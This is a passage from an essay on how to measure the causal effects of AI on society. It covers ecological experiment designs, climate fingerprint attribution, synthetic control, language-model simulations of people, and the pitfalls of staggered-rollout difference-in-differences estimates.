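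The two sides agree more than the tone of their papers suggests. In a 2004 reply, Hurlbert noted that valid tests exist for certain kinds of unreplicated experiment. Oksanen, in *The devil lies in details*, conceded that the label "pseudoreplication" is fair when ecologists present results from a sloppy design as a statistical demonstration of an effect. The two sides still disagree on how far to trust expert judgement about other causes.

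That disagreement matters a great deal for AI. If unemployment among graduates rises in the years after companies adopt AI, a survey of ten million graduates will measure the rise very precisely, but it won't rule out higher interest rates or a trade war as the cause. In Oksanen's terms, s is already tiny for most national statistics, and nearly all the uncertainty is in l.

### A lake that could not explain itself alone

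A large change to a single unit can still be impossible to interpret. In 1991, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues divided Long Lake with curtains to learn how nutrients and the food web together affect the growth of algae (*Evaluating Alternative Explanations in Ecosystem Experiments*, 1998). The curtain unexpectedly changed the flow of water into the eastern basin, which became browner and more acidic. Fish declined there, and larger water fleas, which eat algae, took over. In 1993 the team began adding phosphorus and nitrogen.

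Carpenter and colleagues used the eastern basin and an untreated reference lake to compare eight explanations for the changes in the algae. None was significantly better than assuming that the amount of algae varied randomly around an average. They could not detect an effect of phosphorus even though they had increased its supply sixtyfold. The water had become browner while they were adding phosphorus, and the browning had also changed the grazing, so they couldn't separate the three causes.

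They then added data from the western basin and from a third lake, both of which had received similar doses of phosphorus. Both had clear water, but one had large water fleas and the other had mostly small ones. These contrasts let them measure the effects of phosphorus, water colour and grazing. A model that combined the three effects made the observations more than a million times as likely as the random model did.

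Carpenter and colleagues conclude that when scientists have only a few lakes, they may learn more by treating each one differently than by treating them all alike. This supports their case against insisting on replicates, but it weakens the case for relying on a single unit. A country whose companies adopt AI while its population ages and its trade shrinks is like the eastern basin, and needs to be compared with countries undergoing a different mix of changes.

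### Before-after-control-impact and randomized intervention analysis

Ecologists have developed several designs for judging a change in one unit. *Before-after-control-impact* (BACI) measures a treated unit and a reference unit both before and after the treatment. If A is the treated unit and B the reference, the estimated effect is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

The trout example used the simplest version of this design, subtracting the open lake's gain of 200 fish from the closed lake's gain of 300. The calculation assumes that, without the closure, both lakes would have gained the same number. Hurlbert considers such assumptions unreasonable, because the difference between two similar lakes is always changing.

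He also points out that scientists have to decide how to measure the difference. If the open lake had started with 500 trout and ended with 600, it would have gained 100 fish, or 20%. Subtracting 100 from the closed lake's gain gives an effect of 200 fish. But if the closed lake's population would also have grown by 20% without the closure, the effect is only 100 fish. Several years of counts from before the closure would help them choose by showing whether the difference or the ratio between the lakes had been steadier.

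*Randomized intervention analysis* uses such repeated counts to check whether the difference between the lakes really shifted. Suppose the closed lake's count minus the open lake's count was 10, −20, 30 and 0 in the four years before the closure, and 90, 110, 70 and 130 in the four years after. The average difference rose from 5 to 100, a shift of 95. A computer then reassigns the eight numbers to "before" and "after", four to each, in all 70 possible ways or a large random selection of them, and recalculates the shift each time. Only the real arrangement and its exact reverse produce a shift as large as 95 in either direction, so the probability of one that large by chance is 2 in 70, about 3%.

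The result means something probably changed between the two periods, but it doesn't show what. A disease that reached the open lake in the year of the closure could produce the same numbers. The 3% is also too low if good years tend to follow good years, because then the eight differences are not independent.

### Interrupted time series

An *interrupted time series* does without a reference unit and compares the treated unit with its own past trend. The usual model is

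Y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

Here Y is the outcome, t is time, and T is the date of the change. D is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The numbers a and b describe the old trend, c is the jump at T, and d is the change in slope after T. Researchers estimate all four from the data and extend the old trend forward to estimate the counterfactual.

Projecting the earlier trend forward works well for a jump that appears within weeks of a new rule. It becomes unreliable over longer periods, because the counterfactual depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the trend. Suppose a measure of national output has risen from 82 to 100 over ten years. A straight line and steady growth of 2% a year fit that record almost equally well. Twenty years later, the straight line gives 136 and steady growth gives 149, so researchers who choose different trends could disagree about whether AI has raised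 or lowered output.

An interrupted time series also needs a date for the interruption, such as the day a ban on a chemical took effect. The AI transition has many possible dates, including the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but most of a new model's effects come later, as organisations change how they work. A researcher who picks the date after seeing the data can make many ordinary fluctuations look like the effect of AI.

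### Turning a treatment on and off

In a *reversal design*, researchers introduce a treatment, withdraw it and often introduce it again. A *switchback* does this many times, usually in random order. Walters's proposal to alternate high and ordinary flows on the Columbia River was of this type. A hospital could use an AI system to sort emergency patients in 26 randomly chosen weeks of the year and do without it in the other 26. An epidemic or a staff shortage would then probably affect weeks with and without the system, so repeated switching gives some protection against unrelated shocks even when there is only one hospital.

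The effect has to fade quickly once the treatment stops. If the AI system improves accuracy by 10 percentage points, and 60% of that gain persists in the weeks without it because nurses have picked up its methods, the hospital will measure a gain of only 4 points. Leaving a gap after each switch helps when the carryover is brief, but not when the damage is slow. If nurses gradually lose the ability to sort patients themselves, the weeks without AI get worse too, and the comparison may make the system look better than it is.

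Reversals sometimes happen without anyone planning them as experiments. In spring 2023 OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. Researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours before, during and after the block. But many Italians could still reach ChatGPT by connecting through another country, and four weeks is too short to show what people would do if they lost it permanently.

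### Which designs the AI transition allows

The four designs depend on different conditions, and the transition as a whole meets few of them.

| Design | Conditions | Does the AI transition as a whole meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Before-after-control-impact | An untreated reference unit, a stable difference between the units, and no shock that affects only one of them | No, once AI has reached every country |
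| Randomized intervention analysis | The same, with repeated measurements of both units that are close to independent | No, for the same reason |
| Interrupted time series | A long earlier record, a stable trend, a clear starting date, and no other shock at the same time | Only the first, and only for some outcomes |
| Reversal or switchback | A treatment that people can withdraw, and carryover that fades quickly | No, although many individual uses of AI do |

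Once AI has reached the whole world, researchers can still use only one of these designs, the interrupted time series, which relies entirely on a forecast from past data. Synthetic control tries to supply the missing comparison from other units, and climate attribution tries to supply it from models.

Researchers can strengthen an interrupted time series by looking at several outcomes together. If AI is reducing translators' pay, the fall should be largest for the languages that models handle best, and it should follow improvements in the models. Plumbers' pay should hardly change. A recession would probably affect both occupations, and there would be no reason for its effect to differ by language. Comparing these outcomes restores some of the contrast that Carpenter and colleagues got from their extra lakes. The comparison is imperfect because translators may retrain as plumbers and lower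 plumbers' pay too.

The method works best for effects that differ among groups within one society. It is much less useful for outcomes that exist only once, such as the balance of power among states, because there is no comparison group like the plumbers.

### What makes a single case convincing

The Lake 226 experiment was convincing because the effect was large and sudden, the mechanism was plausible, the researchers had made predictions beforehand, and rival explanations failed. Cosmologists, who have only one universe to study, rely on similar evidence. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated that if the universe had begun in a hot, dense state, faint radiation at about 5 degrees above absolute zero should still fill space. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported radiation at about 3.5 degrees, coming from every direction. The main rival theory, that the universe had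 always looked much the same, had not predicted this radiation and never explained it convincingly.

Oksanen thinks one test can be enough if the researcher makes the prediction before seeing the result, the prediction leaves little room for excuses if it fails, and it is unlikely to come true if the hypothesis is wrong. Bayes' theorem shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being right. If its prediction has an 80% chance of coming true when the hypothesis is right and a 2% chance otherwise, one success raises the probability of the hypothesis to about 82%. If the prediction is vaguer and those chances are 95% and 80%, one success raises the probability only to about 12%.

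The 2% is hard to choose. Oksanen himself doubts that such probabilities are objective enough for published work, because scientists would have to get them by asking colleagues, and that process would be easy to manipulate. Many of the people best placed to give an estimate for AI also work for the companies that sell it.

There are also so many predictions about AI that some will come true by luck. If fifty people each make an independent prediction with a 2% chance of coming true by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Judging whether a correct forecast reflects more than luck therefore requires looking at the forecaster's other forecasts, including the failures.

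The transition may well have large effects, but they may not be sudden. If an outcome normally varies by about 2% a year, a 10% change in one year stands out. The same change spread over ten years is about 1% a year, which is easy to mistake for ordinary drift or the effect of something else. A gradual transition would give people time to correct mistakes, but it would probably also make it harder to tell which mistakes AI is causing.

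Unless people can switch a treatment on and off, these designs need measurements from before the change, which nobody can collect afterwards. A government that wants to know in 2040 whether AI has weakened people's ability to write, do arithmetic or judge evidence needs results from people who grew up without it. Many of today's adults did, so it could test a large sample of them now and give the same test to people of the same ages every few years. It may already be too late to get a clean baseline for teenagers' writing in countries where most pupils use chatbots, and researchers there will have to rely on old exam scripts.

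## The view that the missing control can be modelled

Measurements from before AI can show how much a society has changed, but not how it would have changed without AI. Eventually there may be no society without AI to compare it with, so some researchers want to simulate one. They would run a model of the world once with AI and once without it, and treat the difference between the two runs as the effect of AI.

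Climate scientists have modelled the missing control for the whole Earth, and their main conclusion is about as secure as any in the study of large systems. Economists use a related method called synthetic control, which builds the missing comparison from real places. The newest approach uses language models to simulate people, and it has done poorly in the most demanding test so far.

### Running the same century twice

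A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells, typically about 100 km across, and uses the laws of physics to calculate how heat, air and water move between them. Scientists run it from 1850 to the present with all the main influences on the climate. These include greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions, changes in the sun, and aerosols, which are airborne particles that mostly cool the surface by reflecting sunlight. Then they run it again with only the volcanoes and the sun, as a substitute for the control that the Earth lacks.

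The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews this work for governments. In its latest assessment, *Human Influence on the Climate System* (Eyring, Gillett and colleagues, 2021) compares the temperature record with model runs that include human influence and runs that include only natural factors. Only the runs with human influence reproduce the observed warming. On every continent except Antarctica, recent temperatures are outside the range of the natural-only runs.

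The climate also varies without outside influence, as when El Niño warms the Pacific. Scientists estimate the size of this variation from further model runs in which all the influences stay constant. The variation can hide or exaggerate a trend for a decade or two, but it matters much less over a century. Eyring and colleagues put the natural contribution to the warming since 1850 at between −0.23°C and +0.23°C, compared with a total of about 1.1°C.

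### How fingerprint regression corrects the model

Simply subtracting one run from the other would give the wrong answer if the model reacted too strongly to greenhouse gases. Climate scientists therefore use the model mainly for the *pattern* of each effect, and let the observations determine its size. The method is called fingerprint regression:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + ε

Here y is the observed change across many places and years. Each x is a fingerprint, the pattern of change the model produces in response to one cause, such as greenhouse gases, other human influences, or the sun and volcanoes. The remainder, ε, is natural variability. The regression finds the scaling factors, β₁ to β₃, that best fit the observations.

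If the plausible range for a scaling factor excludes zero, scientists say they have detected that cause. If the range also includes one, the model has the size of the effect about right. Suppose a model gives 1.4°C of human-caused warming, and the best-fitting scaling factor is 0.8, with a range from 0.7 to 0.9. The model overestimates the warming, and the corrected estimate is 1.12°C, with a range from 0.98°C to 1.26°C.

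The method can separate two causes only if their fingerprints differ. A brighter sun would have warmed both the lower and the upper atmosphere. Instead, the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled, as physicists expect from greenhouse gases and ozone loss.

The equation also assumes that the effects of different causes add up, which is roughly true for temperature over large areas, and it requires a good estimate of natural variability. If the model's climate varies too little, scientists may mistake an ordinary fluctuation for a human effect, so they check that the variation left over after the regression is about as large as the natural variability in the model.

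### How much of the warming people have caused

Eyring and colleagues estimate that people had warmed the world by 1.07°C by 2010–2019, compared with 1850–1900, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. The observed warming was 1.06°C. Their estimate is the average of three studies, which used different methods and found 1.03°C, 1.06°C and 1.11°C. Each study gave a 90% confidence range, but the IPCC authors called the combined range only "likely", which they define as a probability of at least 66%. They chose the lower confidence level because the studies may share weaknesses that agreement between them would not reveal.

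*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) updates the figures using the IPCC's methods, but it is not an IPCC report.

| Cause | Effect on average temperature in 2016–2025, compared with 1850–1900 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | +1.52°C | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Other human influences, mainly aerosols | −0.28°C | −0.8 to 0.1 |
| All human influences together | +1.24°C | 1.0 to 1.5 |
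| Sun and volcanoes | +0.04°C | −0.1 to 0.2 |

For 2025 alone, Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37°C, with a likely range of 1.1°C to 1.7°C.

Scientists know the total effect of human activity on temperature better than they know its parts. Thermometers measure only the combined result, and several combinations of heating and cooling fit it equally well. Greenhouse gases could have added 1.4°C while aerosols took away 0.2°C, or the figures could be 1.9°C and 0.7°C. If aerosols have offset a lot of warming, greenhouse gases have a stronger effect than the measured warming suggests, and the planet will warm further as the air gets cleaner.

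This is one reason why scientists remain less sure about *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Another is the uncertain response of clouds. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had put the figure between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, so four decades of research reduced the uncertainty but did not remove it.

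Something similar could happen with AI. Economists might establish that AI had raised unemployment by one percentage point without knowing whether it had destroyed a few jobs or destroyed many and created almost as many new ones. The two cases would call for different policies and might lead to very different results ten years later.

### Why climate scientists can trust their models

Physicists have understood for more than a century how greenhouse gases warm the surface, and the same physical laws apply with and without human emissions. Scientists can therefore test climate models on past changes that people did not cause, which are in effect other treatments applied to the same planet. The models reproduce the cooling that followed large volcanic eruptions over the past thousand years, and as a group they match the average temperature of past periods with much more or much less carbon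 dioxide.

Scientists can also compare many models from different research groups. The average of these models usually matches observations better than any one of them, because some of their errors cancel out.

The evidence includes more than thermometer readings. The oceans have warmed to great depths and Arctic sea ice has shrunk. Salty parts of the ocean have become saltier and fresher parts fresher, a pattern that models reproduce only when they include the rise in greenhouse gases. An unknown natural cause would have to produce all of these changes at once.

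Most of the models still exaggerate the warming high above the tropics, and they generally fail to reproduce a small past increase in Antarctic sea ice. The latest models also all use the same estimates of past emissions and other influences, so averaging the models would not remove an error in those estimates. Eyring and colleagues add that a model's agreement with the temperature record is weaker evidence if its builders adjusted it to agree.

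Even with these advantages, the work took a long time. The IPCC's 1995 report said only that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. Its 2013 report said it was extremely likely that people had caused more than half of the warming since 1951, and its 2021 report called human influence unequivocal. Emissions rose for most of that period.

### Synthetic control and California's tobacco law

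Synthetic control needs no theory as strong as physics. Instead of simulating the missing control, it builds one from a weighted average of places that did not receive the treatment, known as donors. If place 1 received the treatment and places 2 to J + 1 did not, the estimated effect in year t is

Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … + w_{J+1}Y_{J+1,t})

None of the weights can be negative, and they add up to one. Researchers choose them so that the weighted average closely matches the treated place in the years before the change. If the match holds for many years before the change, they have some reason to think it would have continued had the change not happened.

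The best-known example is Proposition 99, a California law that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales were falling throughout the United States, so the fall in California after 1989 doesn't show the law's effect. A simple average of other states was also a poor comparison, because Californians bought about 90 packs per person in 1988, while the average in the states available for comparison was about 114.

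In 2010 the social scientists Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller published an analysis that used 38 of those states as donors. The best match for California was about 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut. Sales in this synthetic California closely followed those in the real one from 1970 to 1988, when the synthetic figure was about 92 packs per person. By 2000, sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic one.

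To check whether chance could produce a gap like this, they ran *placebo tests*. For each of the 38 donor states, they pretended that it had passed the law in 1989, built a synthetic version of it from the others, and measured the gap between the two. A state that never matched its synthetic version would show a large gap anyway, so they compared each state's gap after 1989 with its gap before. Relative to its earlier gap, California's later gap was the largest of the 39 states.

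If a lottery had decided which state got the law, California would have had a 1 in 39 chance of coming first, or about 2.6%. That is the smallest p-value the test can give, however large the law's effect. With J donors the minimum is 1/(J + 1), so a study needs at least 20 donors to get below 5%. California got the law because its voters chose it, not by lottery, so the p-value can't rule out some other change in California at about the same time.

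The researchers had 38 donors after excluding 11 other states and the District of Columbia. Those 11 states had introduced large anti-tobacco programmes or tax rises, so they could no longer be used to estimate what happens without such measures. As a popular policy spreads, fewer places remain that could serve as controls. Once every country has adopted AI, there are no donors to average and the smallest possible p-value is 1.

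Comparing countries that use a lot of AI with countries that use a little would not measure the effect of AI relative to a world without it. Suppose AI raises output by 10% in a country that adopts it heavily and by 6% in the donor countries used to model its control. Synthetic control would estimate an effect of 4%. If the donors instead use no AI but lose 2% of their output to competition from the adopting country, the estimate would be about 12%. A close match between the country and its donors before AI was adopted would not reveal either error.

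The method also has trouble with extreme cases. A weighted average cannot be higher than the highest value in it, so no combination of other countries can match one that was already ahead of all of them in computing power or AI research. That country's transition is likely to be the one people most want to understand.

### Simulating people with language models

If no real society can serve as the control, researchers could try to create artificial ones. A language model can simulate a person with a given age, education and personality, and hundreds of these simulated people can trade, argue and vote in a simulated town. Researchers can then change a rule and run the same town again.

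Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, propose modelling the missing control for companies that are introducing AI. Each simulated employee would copy a real one who had consented, using staff records, psychological questionnaires and data from workplace software. A company with three plans for introducing an AI tool can normally try only one on a given group of staff. With simulated staff, it could try all three and compare the results day by day.

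Their article is a proposal and gives no test results. It also notes that people who agree to have a digital copy may trust management more than people who refuse. If the staff most suspicious of AI are missing from the simulation, the plans will look more popular than they are.

The important test is whether simulated people respond to a change as real people do. Early results for simple cases were fairly encouraging. In 2025 Cui, Li and Zhou reported on 156 psychology and management experiments in which people read a short scenario and answered questions. Language models put in the participants' place reproduced roughly three-quarters of the main effects. But when the original experiment found no effect, the models usually produced one.

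In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which simulated people interact over several rounds. They rebuilt 30 classic experiments on matters such as cooperation, reputation and voting, changed one factor in each, and checked whether the group's behaviour moved in the same direction as in the human studies. They tested eight language models, each with five different sets of participants. They also gave each model a description of every experiment and asked it to predict the direction of the change.

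| Average result out of 30 experiments | Right direction | No effect | Wrong direction | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, predicting | 27.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Best model, simulating | 19.8 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.45 |
| Weakest model, predicting | 22.8 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 0.53 |
| Weakest model, simulating | 14.8 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 0.14 |

The net score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so guessing would give about zero. All eight models did worse at simulating an effect than at predicting it. Memory may explain part of this gap, because the experiments are famous and the models have probably read about them. But giving the best model its own prediction beforehand did not significantly improve its simulations.

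Zheng and colleagues explain how a model can be right about each person and still get the group wrong. Suppose two people each choose heads or tails at random, then choose again, and succeed if their second choices match. The first person always repeats their earlier choice. If the second person can't see that choice, the pair matches half the time. If the second person can see it, real people copy it and always match, while a simulated person might do the opposite and never match. Each individual still chooses heads half the time, so a researcher who looked only at individual choices would miss that showing the first choice helps the real pair and hurts the simulated one.

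Errors like this can build up when people respond to one another repeatedly. The simulations did worse on experiments with more steps between the change and the result. On average, the eight models scored 0.53 on markets, reputation and labour, 0.15 on culture and norms, and 0.01 on networks and communication. Many of the hardest questions about AI concern the last two areas. These differences between areas are uncertain because there were only 30 experiments.

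The results also depended on how the researchers phrased the instructions. When they reworded a general role-playing instruction, intending no change in meaning, the best model's score ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. Someone who wanted a particular answer could keep rewording the instructions until they got it.

The study counted even a minute difference as an effect, so a simulation could pass while getting the effect's size completely wrong. But it did not include the most capable models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and later models may do better.

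### A thousand runs of one model

Simulations of people can be very convincing to read, but Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Causal* that this doesn't show whether a policy will work. They recommend a way of defining cause and effect that researchers developed for attributing extreme weather to climate change.

One example is a program that replies to the first rude message in an online discussion. In a made-up simulation, 30% of discussions turn into serious harassment without the program and 8% with it. If the program never makes a discussion worse, it prevents harassment in 22% of them. So about 73% (22 out of 30) of the discussions that turned into harassment without the program would have stayed civil with it. Only about 24% (22 out of 92) of the discussions that stayed civil with the program would have turned into harassment without it. A moderator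 deciding what caused a particular incident would want the first figure, while a company deciding whether to use the program everywhere would want the second.

Goyal and colleagues call such figures "simulator-conditional" because they are true of the simulation but may be false of the real community. Suppose real users find the automatic replies patronizing, and 25% of their discussions still turn nasty. The 73% then falls to 17%, even if the program makes no discussion worse. Simulating another million discussions would not reveal this.

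Repeated runs are replicates of the model and not of the world. Treating them as evidence about the world is a form of pseudoreplication, much like taking hundreds of water samples from one pond. Suppose a simulation is wrong by 5 percentage points on average, and single runs scatter around that wrong average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The typical error of the average of n runs is

√(5² + 10²/n)

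This is about 11 points for one run, 5.1 for a hundred and 5.0 for ten thousand, because extra runs reduce the scatter but not the bias.

Using several language models would help only if they made different mistakes. The earlier comparison of more than 350 models found that they often make the same ones. Climate scientists have a similar problem with models that share inputs, but they can check their models against a century and a half of temperature records. Nobody has a comparable record for the long-term effects of AI on society.

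### Walters's warning and the climate record

Walters would probably have recognized this enthusiasm, since he partly blamed the failure of so many projects on a belief that models could replace field tests. He thought models were useful for organizing what people knew and ruling out bad policies, but not for deciding which of the remaining policies was best.

He gave three reasons why models of rivers and their wildlife had done badly. The models had to connect processes on very different timescales, such as a flood that lasts a day and a forest that takes decades to respond. They lacked data on important processes that are hard to study, such as the survival of young fish. And the historical records for testing them combined the effects of several causes.

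Climate attribution shows that a model can sometimes replace an experiment nobody can run. But climate scientists are least certain where they face the problems that Walters described. Many of the processes that form clouds are too small to resolve in 100 km grid cells, so the models simplify them. Data on past aerosols are poor, and the temperature record mixes their cooling with the warming from greenhouse gases. This is why the range for climate sensitivity has stayed wide even though the estimate of total human-caused warming has become fairly precise.

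Climate scientists had no second Earth to experiment on, but the agencies that Walters criticized could have changed the flow of a river and watched what happened. They kept modelling instead. For AI, his warning applies most strongly to schools, hospitals and companies, which can run real trials. Vaid and Whillans accept this, and want simulations to help companies choose what to pilot, not to replace the pilot. A government that simulated AI tutors for five years while its schools adopted them without any trial would repeat the agencies' mistake.

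### How far a society changed by AI resembles the climate

The greatest difference from modelling molecules is that people change their behaviour when they learn about a change. The economist Robert Lucas criticised economic models on these grounds in 1976. A pattern that held under an old policy may disappear under a new one because people's expectations change. For example, a model based on past careers might predict that many students will train as translators. If the students read that AI is taking over translation, they will choose something else. They may even do so because of the model's own forecast.

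A model of society without AI would also need a good estimate of how much societies vary anyway. Climate scientists estimate natural variation from long simulations and check the estimate against tree rings and ice cores going back many centuries. Reliable economic statistics cover perhaps two centuries in a few countries, and those centuries include only one industrial revolution. If output grew by 5% a year in the 2030s, nobody could use the historical record to estimate how often rich countries grow that fast by chance.

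Measuring the cause is more promising. Climate scientists know the concentration of carbon dioxide very accurately, and it is nearly the same in every country. Researchers could use AI companies' records to measure the use of AI by occupation, region and month. The records are private, and in a count of messages, one that corrects someone's spelling counts the same as one that replaces an afternoon of a lawyer's work, but governments and researchers could overcome both problems.

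Distinct patterns are the part of the method that carries over best. The previous section compared translators with plumbers, and fingerprint regression could extend this to hundreds of occupations:

change in pay = β₁ × (pattern expected from AI) + β₂ × (pattern expected from interest rates) + β₃ × (pattern expected from trade) + ordinary variation

Higher interest rates mostly hurt builders and car makers, and foreign competition mostly hurts manufacturers. AI should mainly affect people who work with text, images and code. With data from many countries, the regression could separate these three causes reasonably well if researchers had written down the expected patterns beforehand.

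A modelled control would be less good at measuring an effect that AI has on everyone. Suppose AI lowers all pay by 3% and translators' pay by a further 10%. Comparing occupations would reveal the 10% but not the 3%. In climate models, physics connects the pattern of warming to its overall size, so the pattern is evidence about the total. Economists have no theory that reliably connects the pattern of AI's effects to their overall size.

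The effects of AI and the recession may also not be additive. Companies often automate most during a recession, when they are already cutting staff, so some job losses would occur only because AI and the recession coincided. The regression would have to divide these losses between the two causes, even though neither alone would have produced them.

Finally, researchers may have little time to collect data. The IPCC took 26 years to move from calling human influence on the climate "discernible" to calling it "unequivocal". If AI transformed society within ten years, researchers would have ten annual observations, although very large effects would be easier to detect than the early signs of global warming.

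### Predictions that would justify more trust

A model that fits the past may have been adjusted to fit it. Predictions published in advance are better evidence, and climate scientists have made some that held up. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA predicted that the world would cool by about half a degree by late 1992. It cooled by roughly that much and then recovered. Eyring and colleagues report that the warming since 1990 has confirmed the projections in the IPCC's first report, once they allow for the difference between assumed and actual emissions.

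A climate model predicts what will happen if emissions follow a certain path, and doesn't have to predict the path. People who model the effects of AI could do the same. Suppose one of them predicts that entry-level jobs in accounting will fall by 6% if 30% of firms adopt AI, and only 15% of firms do. The modeller should run the original model again with the lower figure and compare the new result with what happened. This works only if an independent body has stored the original model, so that nobody can improve it in the meantime.

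Researchers could first test simulated societies on trials that will finish within a year or two. Before each result appears, they would publish the expected direction and size of the effect, a 90% range, and the exact wording of their instructions to the model. Getting the direction right in at least 15 of 20 trials would not be enough to show that a simulation is useful. Someone tossing a coin would have only a 2% chance of doing so well, but if 80% of trials of AI in offices find that it saves time, anyone who always predicts a saving will be right in about 16 of 20. A useful simulation would have to do better than that rule, better than human experts, and better than the same language model when someone simply asks it for a prediction. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, simply asking the model worked better than simulation every time.

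The ranges also need testing, since about nine in ten of the 90% ranges should contain the true result. The most informative trials would be those where the simulation's prediction differs from everyone else's, particularly if they involve people influencing one another for months. A simulation that correctly predicted several such surprising results would deserve much more trust than one that reproduced every textbook experiment.

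## Staggered rollout, and whether regions stay separate

A government can introduce an AI system in some regions a few years before others. Until the later regions adopt it, they serve as a real control group rather than a modelled one, showing roughly what would have happened without the system. This *staggered rollout* suits a technology that most regions expect to adopt eventually, because no region has to give it up permanently.

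Regions still waiting to adopt are good controls only if adoption elsewhere doesn't affect them. It often does, because regions of one country trade with each other, compete for the same investment and use the same internet.

### How waiting regions serve as controls

Ideally, a lottery decides the order in which regions get AI. If officials choose, rich or well-run regions will probably go first, as they did in most of China's policy experiments, and AI will get the credit for advantages those regions already had.

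Researchers usually analyse the results with this model:

Y_it = α_i + β_t + τ·D_it + ε_it

Y_it is the outcome in region i in period t, such as output per worker. The region effect, α_i, allows for some regions always being richer than others, and the period effect, β_t, for anything that happens to every region at once, such as a recession. D_it is 0 until the region adopts AI and 1 from then on, and ε_it is random error. τ is the effect of adoption, assumed to be the same in every region and period.

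In the following made-up example, region A adopts AI in year 2 and region B in year 3. Researchers would see only the actual figures.

| Year | A, actual | A without AI | B, actual | B without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 107 | 103 | 93 | 93 |
| 3 | 120 | 106 | 100 | 96 |

Between years 1 and 2, region A gains 7, while region B, which does not yet have AI, gains 3. The difference of 4 is the true effect of AI in region A that year.

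This works because the two regions would have grown by the same amount without AI, and because region B did not change in advance. With enough regions, a lottery makes the first condition plausible, but it does not guarantee the second. If firms in region B know AI is coming next year, they may stop hiring now. Region B then loses jobs while it is serving as the control, and AI looks less harmful to employment in region A than it is.

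Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021) note in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* that if people start to react a known number of periods before adoption, researchers can count adoption from that earlier date. If people might have started reacting at any time, and every region eventually adopts AI, the data may not show whether steady growth in every region is an ordinary trend that AI did not change or consists entirely of preparation for AI followed by its effects.

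### The salmon hatcheries and the warm ocean

A comparison with untreated units can still mislead if every treatment starts at about the same time. Walters and Holling give the example of a $300 million programme, begun in 1974, to increase Canada's stocks of Pacific salmon. The plan was to spend ten years mainly on pilot studies of different methods and then expand the best ones, but most of the early money went to large hatcheries. Hatchery staff put coded tags in young fish to measure survival at sea. Survival was good at first but then collapsed among fish from several hatcheries, especially chinook, and stayed low.

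The programme's biologists blamed the North Pacific, which had been warm since the late 1970s. Wild salmon lived in the same ocean, so they were the obvious control, and their survival had not fallen consistently. Supporters of the hatcheries replied that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warm water, perhaps because more of them carried diseases that heat makes worse. Researchers could not refute this by ruling out particular diseases, because some other mechanism might make hatchery fish more sensitive.

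Statisticians call this a *time-treatment interaction*, where the effect of a treatment depends on conditions at the time. If every hatchery opens at the start of 1975, the fifth year of operation is 1979 for all of them, and nobody can tell whether a bad fifth year is due to the hatcheries' age or to the ocean in 1979. Adding more hatcheries that opened in 1975, or more wild populations, would not help.

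For such cases, Walters and his colleagues propose starting the treatment in different units on different dates. This is called a staircase design because the treated part looks like a staircase on a chart with a row for each unit and a column for each year. Suppose one hatchery opens in 1975 and another in 1985. If something about hatcheries makes survival fall, it will fall at each one a few years after opening. If the ocean is responsible, survival will be poor at both in the same years.

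Walters and Holling estimated that such a test would take about 25 years, not the planned ten. A few hatcheries did open in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and they seemed to show the same drop from high survival to low. Their early success came when the ocean was already warm, which counts against the warm-water explanation. But there were only a few, and nobody had chosen their opening dates at random.

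With AI, the treatment also changes over time. A company that introduced a chatbot in 2023 started with a much weaker model than one that did so in 2026, and in a different economy. If their first-year results differ, it is hard to tell whether the model or the economy is responsible. Staggered dates help to separate some of these explanations, because the two companies can also be compared in 2026, when they may be using the same model. A difference between them could then show what three years of experience adds.

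### Why the usual estimate can have the wrong sign

In year 3 of the two-region example, AI adds 14 in region A and 4 in region B. It has never done harm, but fitting the standard model to all six actual figures gives an effect of −1.

The model gets this result by averaging two comparisons. The first, between years 1 and 2, is sound and gives 4. The second uses region A as the control when region B adopts AI in year 3. Region B gains 7 that year and region A gains 13, so this comparison gives −6. But only 3 of region A's 13 is ordinary growth. The other 10 comes from AI becoming more useful there, and the calculation subtracts it as though region B would have gained it without adopting AI.

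Borusyak and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden". For two regions and three periods, they show that the standard model estimates

τ = τ_A2 + ½τ_B3 − ½τ_A3

where τ_A3, for example, is the true effect in region A in year 3. The minus sign means that the more AI helps region A in the long run, the smaller the estimate becomes.

Choosing the dates by lottery does not remove this problem. Athey and Imbens (2018) show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that with random dates, the standard method gives an unbiased estimate of a particular weighted average of the effects. However, the survey *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) explains that some of the weights are generally negative, so the average can be below zero even if every effect in it is positive.

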